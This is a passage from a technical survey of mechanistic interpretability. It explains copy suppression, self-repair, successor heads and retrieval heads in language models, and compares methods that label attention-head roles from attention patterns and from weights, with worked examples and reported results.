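A negative head whose contribution to the right answer goes from −2 to −0.5 has repaired 1.5 logits, even though its contribution is still negative. On one task, the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. This percentage is a share of the compensation by later components, not of the damage. Backup name movers accounted for some of the rest by copying the name more.

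The two negative heads also compensate for each other. L11H10 suppresses a token less when L10H7 has already lowered its logit, and more when L10H7's output is missing. Up to half of L10H7's small indirect effect on the loss passes through its effect on L11H10.

The explanation is still incomplete, even for the name task. The researchers broke down L10H7's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" by source. As expected, the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 contributed most. But the part of their output along the unembedding vector of "Mary" mattered slightly less than the part perpendicular to it, so the name movers evidently send L10H7 information beyond a prediction of the name.

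*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later identified two other kinds of self-repair on the full distribution. In the first, final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so if ablating a head makes the stream smaller, the remaining outputs are scaled up. In the second, small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase part of a head's output stop doing so when that output is missing. This resembles copy suppression, but in MLPs. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so the 39% from the name task doesn't reliably predict the amount on other texts. *The Hydra Effect* also found late MLP layers that lower the probability of the model's most likely next token, so attention heads aren't the only components that do this.

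### Why a model might learn to suppress copying

The copy suppression paper considers three possible reasons why a model would copy a token in one layer and suppress it in a later one. Suppression heads might keep the model from being overconfident, since a confident prediction that turns out wrong incurs a large loss. Alternatively, early heads might learn the crude rule that a word is more likely once it has appeared, and later heads might learn to correct it. In models like GPT-2, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the heads might also counteract the resulting tendency to repeat the current token.

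Removing L10H7's direct effect is enough to turn GPT-2 small from an overconfident model into an underconfident one. This influence on confidence could be a side effect, however, since a head may form for one reason and end up being useful for another. Shared embedding and unembedding matrices can't be the whole explanation for copy suppression, because a weaker form of it also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

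The researchers proposed checking whether suppression develops alongside copying during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models through training on the name task and found that copying came first. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in 31.7% of cases, worse than chance, because a set of heads was copying the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.804. At this stage, the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second occurrence. Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the finished head's weights into the early model and repeated the experiment in two larger models. The transplants produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training brought.

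This order fits the idea that suppression corrects crude copying, but it isn't direct evidence about L10H7, because the Pythia head suppresses the wrong name and L10H7 suppresses the right one. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) also complicates the idea, because in its small list-sorting models a copying head and a copy-suppressing head work in parallel, so the second can't respond to the first's output. Suppression in these models seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's output rather than correct a mistake already in the residual stream.

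L10H7 may also be an unusually clear case. The published version of *Copy Suppression* reports heads of this kind in Llama-2 7B and 13B, but with much smaller effects. On the name task, the Llama-2 models showed no division between heads that favour the right name and heads that oppose it, so they probably solve the task differently. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the copy suppression results, reports finding no other head as clean as L10H7.

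### Successor heads

A successor head takes an item in an ordered sequence and promotes the next one. The idea grew out of work on prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, by Gould, Ho and colleagues, found that just two heads, one of them L9H1, could do most of this task, and that the result extended to months and numbers. A December 2023 paper by Gould and other co-authors introduced the term "successor head" and reported such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

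The test for a successor head uses the same kind of OV matrix as the test for copy suppression, again with the first MLP included. The difference is in which entries should stand out. For copy suppression, the diagonal should be strongly negative. For succession, the largest entry in the column for "Monday" should be in the row for "Tuesday". If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the items of a sequence, and only ordered items count as possible outputs, the successor score is

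$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{y}\; u_y^{\top} W_O W_V\, \tilde e_{t_k} = t_{k+1}\right],$$

the fraction of items that the head maps to their successor.

A successor head can use one matrix to increment numbers, days and months. "Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" (2023) found that models represent an item's place in its sequence partly through "mod-10 features", directions that stand for the remainder when the place is divided by 10. The numbers 2, 12 and 32 share one such feature, so a head that maps the feature for 2 to the feature for 3 can increment all of them without a separate rule for each. Editing these features by adding and subtracting vectors changed the head's output. The models represent the sequence an item belongs to separately, which helps the head produce "Tuesday" rather than "2" after "Monday".

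Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, reproduced the basic finding at Anthropic in an 18-layer model. Their best head mapped about 80% of ordered items to their successors, and the second-best about 60%. For "1", the best head scored "2" highest, but "two", "second" and "February" also scored well, as one would expect if an item's place is partly separate from the sequence it belongs to. To check that the weights mattered in practice, they ran the model on whole sequences and ablated each head in turn. The three heads that scored highest on the weights ranked first, third and fifth by ablation effect. The second- and fourth-ranked heads were in earlier layers and scored poorly on the weights, so they may prepare information for the successor heads.

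A head can have a high successor score without doing the incrementing by itself. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that L9H1 in GPT-2 small scores 87.37% on the numerals from 1 to 97, but concludes that MLP 9, which comes directly after this head, does more than L9H1 to find the next item, and that the head may only strengthen the answer or act as a backup. The successor score also assumes that the head attends fully to the item, a weakness it shares with the copying test for name movers.

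Attention patterns are even less reliable evidence here. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose five heads in each of three models by how strongly they attended to the current token, and ablated them while the models continued ordered sequences. In Pythia 1B, this lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Ablating random heads in the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, but with a standard deviation of almost 30, so the chosen heads may not have mattered more than random ones. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 2 points, compared with 21 for random heads. Xu didn't select heads by successor score, so these results aren't evidence against successor heads.

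The term's meaning has also begun to shift. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses "successor-like" for heads that attend from a character to the separator just before it. The paper states that this doesn't imply incrementing, but readers may still assume it does.

### What L12H0 does in ordinary text

The 2023 successor head paper also examined L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B on natural text. The head contributed to succession and to other predictions, including acronyms, such as "WHO" after "World Health Organization (". It also contributed to greater-than prediction, where the next token has to be a larger number than an earlier one, as in the second year of a date range.

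Succession and greater-than are arguably two aspects of one behaviour. In Ameisen and Batson's best successor head, an item almost always lowered the logits of earlier items in its sequence, and "3" and "4" scored fairly well when the input was "1". A head with weights like these would favour larger numbers even when the exact successor is the wrong answer. If L12H0 works the same way, its greater-than behaviour needs no separate mechanism.

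Acronyms are different because making one requires the initial letters of words, with no ordering involved. The paper therefore calls L12H0 polysemantic, while stressing that its separate behaviours can be interpreted. The successor score could not have revealed the acronym behaviour because it uses only ordered items as inputs and outputs. Even a perfect score would not show what a head does when it attends to "Organization".

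Broader testing therefore merged two labels for L10H7 from separate tasks into one, whereas it showed that L12H0's label, though accurate on ordered sequences, left out part of what the head does. The methods also differed. An ablation that keeps only one mechanism can confirm that a label covers much of a head's effect, but it doesn't describe the rest. If such an ablation kept only succession in L12H0, the head's role in acronyms would lower the percentage of the head's effect that the ablation preserved, but the result wouldn't identify acronyms as the reason. Finding them requires an open-ended look at the text in which the head is active.

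The success with L10H7 also depended on changing the label first. "Negative name mover" would have failed on web text, where most of the tokens the head suppresses aren't names. "Copy suppression" works better because it refers to the model's predictions, which exist for any text. But the two older labels don't both apply to every head of this type. In Llama-2, *Copy Suppression* found heads that suppress copied tokens in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences.

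## Detecting roles from attention patterns

Researchers studied the name movers and L10H7 by hand, but they can't do this for every head in a large model. To label thousands of heads, they need a role detector, an automatic procedure that gives heads labels or scores. The simplest detectors use only attention patterns. They run text through the model, score how closely each head's pattern matches a template for the role, and label every head whose score exceeds a threshold. This tests only the part of a role label that describes where the head attends.

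### Scoring a head against a template

The usual test text consists of $n$ random tokens and then the same $n$ tokens again, after a start token at position 0. The second copy occupies positions $n+1$ to $2n$. For a position $i$ in this copy, the earlier copy of the current token is at $i-n$, and the token that followed it is at $i-n+1$. The three most common scores are averages of the attention that a head places on particular positions:

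$$S_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad S_{\text{dup}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n}, \qquad S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

They score previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads respectively. The previous-token score doesn't need any repetition, so it works equally well on other text.

As an example, take "lamp seven cloud lamp seven cloud", so that $n = 3$. Suppose a head has the following attention pattern in the second copy:

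| Current token | start | lamp | seven | cloud | lamp | seven | cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (position 4) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| seven (position 5) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| cloud (position 6) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The induction score is (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.50)/3 = 0.60. The duplicate-token score is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3 = 0.08, and the previous-token score is 0.05. With any threshold below 0.60, this head counts as an induction head. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.17 on all three tests in a sequence this short. With 100 tokens in each copy, it would score 0.007, so a high score is much more informative in longer sequences.

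A common implementation is the *transformer_lens.head_detector* module in TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research. It has built-in templates for the three types of head above, and users can supply others as lower triangular matrices. It compares a head's attention pattern with the template either by multiplying the two matrices entry by entry or by taking the absolute differences between their entries. Users can also exclude attention to the start token and to the current token.

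A token that hasn't occurred before has no induction target, so its row in the induction template is empty, but the head's attention in that row must still sum to one. If the detector uses absolute differences and includes the start token, it penalises induction heads for attending to that token when there is no match.

### One name, several tests

In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues calculate an induction score with the same template as Olsson and colleagues' test, but on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. This score is becoming easier to look up. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data.

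The two scores can differ for the same head. In a random sequence that repeats once, nearly every token in the second copy has a single earlier occurrence, and the token after that occurrence is always the right prediction. In ordinary text, a common word may have many earlier occurrences with different continuations. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) found that some induction heads also use the tokens before an earlier occurrence, which helps them attend to the continuations that predict what comes next. On a random sequence with one repeat, these heads would look the same as simpler ones. The random test can also miss heads. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that some heads that process context may not fall back on induction when the text offers nothing else to use.

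Sometimes the difference is in the template itself. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, investigated whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy rare and common tokens. Their prompts have the form "A B C D … A B C", where the right answer is D. To label the 1,088 heads in five models, they measured the average attention from the final C and applied these thresholds:

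- **previous token:** more than 0.20 on the token just before;
- **BOS sink:** more than 0.30 on the start token (BOS stands for "beginning of sequence");
- **induction:** more than 0.15 on the earlier C.

They divided each value by its threshold, and a head got the label with the highest ratio if that ratio was at least 1.5 times the next highest. Heads with no dominant pattern were labeled "diffuse" if the entropy of their attention was at least 3 bits, which is the entropy of attention spread evenly over eight tokens. Those with lower entropy got the highest-scoring label that passed its threshold, or "diffuse" if none did. These rules give each head only one label.

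The "induction" criterion here is attention to the earlier C, which is the duplicate-token pattern. An induction head in Olsson and colleagues' sense would attend to D. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this. They also ran the classification using attention to D, and the two versions agreed on 86.9% of heads.

That figure overstates how interchangeable the definitions are. The percentages in the paper imply that only about 27 heads had the induction label under the first criterion, whereas 100 heads gave more than 0.15 of their attention to D. The tests disagree on the remaining 13.1%, about 143 heads, which is more than either group. Most heads in these models are BOS sinks or diffuse, so overall agreement can be high even if the two tests select quite different induction heads. The weights support the second test, because heads that attended to D had stronger K-composition with earlier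 previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did, as the induction mechanism requires.

Halving or doubling the thresholds also changed 7% to 35% of the labels. Even with the rules unchanged, labels agreed for only 77% to 87% of heads across three independent draws within the same experiment. The paper's conclusions about groups of heads mostly held despite these changes. For example, BOS sinks were underrepresented in the part of the circuit common to rare and frequent tokens at every threshold tested. But the label for a single head is much less certain, because a different draw could change it.

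### Tests that allow several labels

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) built a detector that can assign several roles to one head. They studied BERT, an early Google model that reads text in both directions, after fine-tuning it on four language tasks. For each role they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The local sieve contains tokens up to two positions away, the syntactic sieve contains grammatically related words, the block sieve contains the current sentence, and the delimiter sieve contains BERT's special tokens.

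Their score, the sieve bias, divides the average attention per token in the sieve by the average attention per token in the whole input. If $S$ is the sieve and $I$ the input, this simplifies to

$$\beta_i = \frac{|I|}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} A_{ij},$$

because the attention weights sum to one. Even attention gives a score of 1. In the "lamp" example, the induction sieve contains one token, and the head can attend to 5, 6 and 7 positions in the three rows. The scores are therefore 3.0, 4.2 and 3.5, with an average of 3.6.

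Pande and colleagues computed each head's sieve bias on 1,000 inputs per task and assigned the head a role if its mean score was significantly above 3 (p < 0.05). They used a statistical test because the scores varied a lot between inputs. One head had a sample average above 3 but failed the test. They tested each role separately, so a head could be assigned several roles.

Many heads had more than one role. Depending on the task, between 42.1% and 88.8% of the heads with a syntactic role also had the local role, with a mean of 70.9%. On average, 73.43% of all heads were delimiter heads and only 9.37% had no role. When the researchers split the four roles into nine finer ones, one head in layer 7 had eight of them.

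This doesn't mean that the head performed eight separate functions. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so a head that attends to nearby tokens will also pass the syntactic test. The correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between local and syntactic scores support this explanation. The threshold is also more lenient than it sounds. In a 100-token input, a one-token sieve needs only 3% of the attention to score 3, so a head can pass several tests while most of its attention is elsewhere. And because the test uses the mean across inputs, a head can pass by attending very strongly to the sieve in a minority of them.

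Someone also has to design each template with a role already in mind. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, avoided this by treating attention patterns as images. They trained a vision model on 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, to fill in the hidden half of each pattern. They then used the vision model's internal representations to cluster the patterns that each head produced on Java code.

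Some clusters matched known types, such as the diagonal stripes typical of induction heads. Others contained square blocks that the researchers hadn't found in earlier work. Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model had only a few clusters, but some heads in the 7- and 15-billion-parameter models had many, so a single template would describe those heads poorly. With random tokens as input, few recognisable patterns remained and the square blocks disappeared, so a detector that uses only random sequences would miss them.

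However, the number of clusters isn't necessarily the number of roles. The method put similar square patterns of different sizes into different clusters, so one behaviour could look like several. People also have to name the clusters themselves.

### Retrieval heads

A retrieval head copies information from a long text into the model's answer. Wu and colleagues introduced the term in 2024, together with a score that depends on the model's output as well as on attention. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. As the model writes its answer, a head earns a point whenever the position it attends to most is in the needle and holds the very token that the model is writing. If $j^*(t)$ is this most-attended position at step $t$, $w_j$ the token at position $j$, $y_t$ the token the model writes, and $N$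 the number of tokens in the needle, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\,j^*(t)\in \text{needle and } w_{j^*(t)} = y_t\right].$$

With a needle of 20 tokens, a head that meets the condition at five steps scores 0.25. A head that attends to the needle only while the model generates other text scores zero. A head that gives 45% of its attention to the right token and 50% to the start of the text also scores zero, because only the most-attended position counts.

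The score doesn't show that the head itself copies the token. If one head attends to "Francisco" and another causes the model to write it, both can receive the point. Researchers therefore need ablations to check whether the heads they find affect the model's output.

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, applied the test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans, and counted a head as passing if it scored at least 0.01. In Qwen2.5-7B, 203 of 784 heads passed in at least one language. Of these, 57.6% passed in all five and 13.3% in only one. In Phi-3.5, a smaller Microsoft model, the figures were 41.5% and 25.9%. A head can therefore pass in English and fail in German on a translation of the same needle. Because the threshold is so low, some of these differences could come from heads that scored close to it.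 The 600 examples in each language also used only three needles.

The original test can't detect a head that reads a word in one language while the model writes its translation, because the two tokens differ. Patel and colleagues put an English needle in an English text and had the model answer in another language. For English answers, the needle and text were in Chinese. Another language model matched each output token to its source token, and a head's score increased when it attended to that source. They call heads that pass this test retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 heads on this test and the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads had two in common for each of English, German and Swahili, six for Chinese and none for Afrikaans.

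The researchers then masked the top 25 heads of each kind while the models answered questions in a single language. In Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks fell by an average of 19.5 points without the retrieval heads and 37.3 points without the retrieval-transition heads. On one of these benchmarks, masking 25 random heads lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Both scores can therefore be used to find heads that matter, but it's less clear that these heads matter because of the roles they're named for. None of the questions required translation, and on the Chinese version of the same benchmark, masking the ordinary retrieval heads lowered accuracy more. Retrieval-transition heads are also mostly in the middle layers and retrieval heads mostly in the last layers, so some of the gap could come from their position in the model.

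### Heads that depart from their average behaviour

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) presents a measure that needs no template or task. It compares a head's output with the output expected from its average behaviour, given only which words are in the text.

The calculation starts with a large sample of text. For each pair of words $s$ and $t$, let $\bar A_{st}$ be the average attention that the head gives to $t$ when $s$ is the current token and $t$ is somewhere in the context. Let $\mu_t$ be the average vector that the head's OV circuit produces from $t$. If each word occurs only once, the predicted attention and output for a particular context are

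$$\hat A_t = \frac{\bar A_{st}}{\sum_{t'} \bar A_{st'}}, \qquad \hat h = \sum_t \hat A_t\,\mu_t,$$

where both sums run over the words in that context. The mean-field deviation is $D = 1 - \cos(h, \hat h)$, where $h$ is the head's actual output. It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose that at "to", a head gives "Mary" and "John" an average attention of 0.3 each when they are present, and "gave" 0.1. In a text with these three words, the predicted weights are these averages rescaled to sum to 1, which gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. If the head actually gives "Mary" 0.8 because of something else in the sentence, its output will differ from the prediction. Even if the attention weights match the prediction, the output can differ because the vector for "Mary" contains information from its context that the average vector lacks. Adler and colleagues measure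 these two contributions separately.

They ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on two million tokens of ordinary web text. For this ranking, they averaged the actual and predicted outputs over all contexts with the same current token before comparing them. These are some of the top 20 heads:

| Head | Rank | Deviation | Induction score on random tokens | Role in earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
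| L1H8 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.00 | none given |
| L9H8 | 8 | 0.312 | 0.02 | none given |
| L5H5 | 9 | 0.288 | 0.93 | induction |
| L9H9 | 11 | 0.262 | 0.45 | name mover |
| L9H6 | 12 | 0.260 | 0.44 | name mover |
| L10H6 | 13 | 0.258 | 0.28 | backup name mover |
| L10H0 | 18 | 0.248 | 0.35 | name mover |
| L10H10 | 20 | 0.246 | 0.15 | backup name mover |

All three of Wang and colleagues' name movers and two of the eight backups are in the top 20, although the method used no sentences about Mary and John. This is good evidence that their output in ordinary text depends on context, but it doesn't show that they move names there. More of their deviation comes from the content of the tokens they attend to than from unusual attention, whereas unusual attention contributes more for L5H5. That difference could partly be an artefact, because the method tracks only the 1,000 most common tokens and pools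 the rest, which probably include most names. The vector for one name may differ from the pooled average even if its context adds nothing.

Whether the name movers count as induction heads depends on the cut-off chosen for the induction score. At 0.1, all five heads in the table would count, and at 0.5 none would.

A high deviation doesn't identify a head's role. The three heads with the highest deviation, including L1H8, mainly carry information about position. L9H8 had no established role and would fail all the standard template tests. When Adler and colleagues decoded the eight contexts where its output departed most from the prediction, they found the document's topic each time. Eight examples are too few to settle what the head does, but the ranking was useful for choosing which head to examine.

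A head with a low deviation can still have a role. The duplicate-token heads L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 rank near the bottom because attention to copies of the current token is easy to predict from the words alone. Several previous-token heads also rank there. The prediction ignores word order, so it is poor for these heads in any one text, but the errors cancel out over many texts. Template tests easily find both kinds of head, so the two methods work well together. L10H7 isn't in the top 20, although its attention depends on what the model is about to predict.

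### Where pattern tests fail

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to do, and it often attends to the first token. On Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, between 35.4% and 67.2% of the heads in each model were BOS sinks. Some of these heads may be active on other inputs, so testing only on copying prompts can miss their roles. Averaging over ordinary text can also hide a head's role. If a head attends to the right token with a weight of 0.9 but its role applies at only one position in 20, its average over all positions can be as low as 0.045.

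Discarding every head that attends to the first token would also be a mistake, because the output of some of these heads still varies with context. L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 in GPT-2 small attend to the first token, so a template test would classify them as sinks, but all three are among the five heads with the highest mean-field deviation.

The opposite error is to assign a head a role based on attention that has little effect. The ablations of induction heads described earlier show that this can happen. One response is to use attention patterns only to narrow the search. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) first ranks heads by the participation ratio of their outputs, roughly the number of directions in which the outputs vary, and then uses attention patterns to select candidates for a particular task.

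Tests that compare tokens also miss matches of meaning or sound. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", as if the rhyme were a repeated token. It then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads in the same model match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score doesn't count any of these matches. Such heads are more common in the middle layers than in the early ones.

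Even the attended token can be misleading. In one text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". It did so because an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at that position.

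## Detecting roles from weights

A role detector that uses only a head's weights needs no text, so its results don't depend on which sequences researchers choose to run. Most such detectors analyze what a head writes rather than where it attends.

### A score for every pair of tokens

The weight tests for copy suppression and successor heads each use a few entries of a very large table, with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The full table is

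$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U, \qquad M_{s,t} = u_t^{\top}\, W_O W_V\, e_s .$$

The rows of $E$ are the token embeddings $e_s$, the columns of $U$ are the unembedding vectors $u_t$, and $W_{VO}$ is the head's OV circuit, transposed so that it acts on rows. As in those tests, each entry of $E W_{VO} U$ gives how much the head changes the logit of token $t$ when it attends fully to token $s$. The row for "France" therefore lists how much the head raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary when it attends fully to "France". Researchers call this projecting the head into vocabulary space.

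GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each head has a table of about 2.5 billion entries. That is too many for anyone to read, so a detector has to summarise the table.

For one role, copying, the eigenvalue test described earlier for induction heads provides a summary. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is that multiple. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination. The combination could be a single word in several spellings, or all plural words against all singular ones. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive eigenvalues is evidence of copying. The usual score is

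$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. It's cheap to calculate, because the OV circuit of a head in GPT-2 small passes through only 64 dimensions. $M$ therefore has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, and they are the same as those of a 64-by-64 matrix. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 appeared to be copying by this measure.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "A" and "B", and a head with

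$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But when the head attends to "A", it lowers the logit of "A" by 1. The eigenvalues of a matrix sum to the total of its diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so a positive sum shows only that the head copies on average.

The score also says nothing about roles other than copying. A head that maps "France" to "Paris" needs a different test.

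### Testing heads against lists of word pairs

In December 2024, Elhelo and Geva turned the table into a general role detector called MAPS. It works as follows:

1. Choose a relation, such as country to capital, and collect pairs of words that express it. Keep the pairs in which both words are single tokens.
2. For each head, calculate the row of $M$ for each source word. In most models, the embedding first goes through the first MLP, as in the copy suppression tests.
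3. Check whether the target word is among the $k$ highest entries in that row.
4. Take the share of pairs that pass. If $D_R$ is the list of pairs for relation $R$ and $m_s$ is the row for $s$, the relation score is

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\,\big].$$

5. If the score is at least 15%, the head counts as implementing the relation.

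Applying the same steps to $-m_s$ detects heads that suppress the target, since the target must then be among the $k$ lowest entries of $m_s$.

Suppose the list has only five pairs, and a head ranks the capitals like this:

| Source | Target | Rank of the target in the source's row | In the top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 | yes |
| Chile | Santiago | 4 | yes |
| England | London | 9 | yes |
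| Egypt | Cairo | 37 | no |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 212 | no |

With $k = 10$, the score is 3/5, or 0.6, and the head easily passes. With $k = 1$, it is 0.2.

Elhelo and Geva used $k = 10$ for most relations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and two Pythia models, and $k = 25$ in two Llama-3.1 models. Llama needed a larger $k$ because its vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens often includes many versions of one word, which would push the target out of the top $k$ if $k$ were smaller. For copying, they used stricter values of 1 and 3.

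Passing the 15% threshold is good evidence that a relation is in a head's weights, even if the head fails on most of the pairs. The actual list of capitals for GPT-2 has 43 pairs, so a head needs only seven of them to count as a country-to-capital head, but a given word has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being among ten tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. A more serious concern is that "France" and "Paris" have similar embeddings, so even a meaningless matrix might map one to the other. The researchers therefore scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

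### Comparing the scores with the running model

The researchers tested up to 20 relations in each model, in four categories: algorithmic (such as a word to its first letter), knowledge (such as a country to its capital), linguistic (such as an adjective to its comparative) and translation. To see whether the scores matched what the heads did, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last word. They did this once with normal attention and once with the head attending only to that word.

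The agreement for copying names, described earlier as near-perfect in Llama-3.1 8B, is weaker in some other models. In Pythia 12B, the correlation for the same relation was 0.86 when the head attended only to the name and 0.57 when it attended normally. In GPT-2 xl, it fell from 0.97 to 0.70. Labels read from the weights are therefore more reliable in context for some models and relations than for others. Some of the weakest correlations arise because no head scores high enough on the relation to leave much to correlate. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the correlation for mapping a job to its workplace ("chef" to "kitchen") was only about 0.45, but no head scored above 0.10 on that relation.

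Many names and places take up several tokens, so single-token words are a special case. On 11 relations with multi-token source words, the correlations were within 0.05 of the single-token values or higher in 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting.

The researchers also ablated heads. For each relation, they ranked the heads by score, set the outputs of the top ones to zero at the last position of the prompt, and measured accuracy on questions such as "The capital of France is". They compared this with removing the same number of random heads, and with the effect of the original ablation on control tasks that use other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

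| Relation | Heads above 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to next year | 22 | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Name copying | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Word to first letter | 13 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
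| Adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

For capitals, accuracy fell to zero while performance on the control tasks didn't drop at all. For comparatives, part of the damage was clearly not specific to that task.

In every row, though, the researchers removed many more heads than passed the 15% threshold. The experiment shows that the ranking identifies heads that matter for the relation, but not that the labeled heads are responsible, since the damage may come partly from heads that scored 5% or less.

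Results in the Llama models were more mixed. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 19 heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing the 154 heads with the highest scores for mapping nouns to pronouns left accuracy unchanged at 0.98. Other heads may have compensated, as the backup name movers do, or the model may choose pronouns in some other way. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

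### Heads that pass several tests

MAPS scores every head in a model, including those that studies of particular circuits did not identify. In GPT-2 small, it correctly classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. It also found 21 other heads that copy names, only six of which are among Wang and colleagues' backup name movers. Elhelo and Geva also count related operations, and report 25 heads in GPT-2 small that earlier analyses had missed. They report 46 in GPT-2 medium, of which 31 copy names and 15 map countries to capitals.

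Head L8H11 in GPT-2 small shows why the earlier work could have missed the newly found heads. Its weights promote the right name for 88% of the names on the list. After "This is a document about", it promoted the name in only 23% of cases. When the prompt was a list in which each name led to a copy of itself ("John->John; Donna->Donna;"), the figure rose to 92%. The OV circuit is the same in both prompts, but the head attends to the name by different amounts. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the name, the heads' behaviour had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores.

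Many heads passed the test for more than one relation. All five name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small also implement other relations, and many of the heads that copy names in GPT-2 medium also map countries to capitals or years to the next year. Among heads with at least one relation, the share with relations from two or more of the four categories was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in each Pythia model and 11% in each Llama model.

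These percentages could understate or overstate the share of heads with several roles. They exclude any role outside the 20 relations. But the target only has to be among the top 10 or 25 tokens, so a head that promotes everything associated with the word it attends to, such as "Paris", "French" and "France" together, could pass several tests with one behaviour. The decline with model size fits the idea that heads can be more specialised in a model that has more of them, but the models differ in more than size. In the Llama models, groups of heads share the same $W_K$ and $W_V$, and heads in one group often implement the same relations. The researchers suggest that this could explain why the 8B model has so few heads with several categories for its size.

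MAPS also leaves out the QK circuit. Judging by the OV circuit alone, induction heads and name movers are both copying heads. They differ in how they choose the token to copy, so MAPS can't distinguish them. It also misses roles that don't involve writing words, such as those of previous-token and S-inhibition heads, whose signals don't correspond to pairs of vocabulary items. This is probably why MAPS finds few relations in early layers, where heads mostly prepare information for later ones.

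### Descriptions without a prepared list

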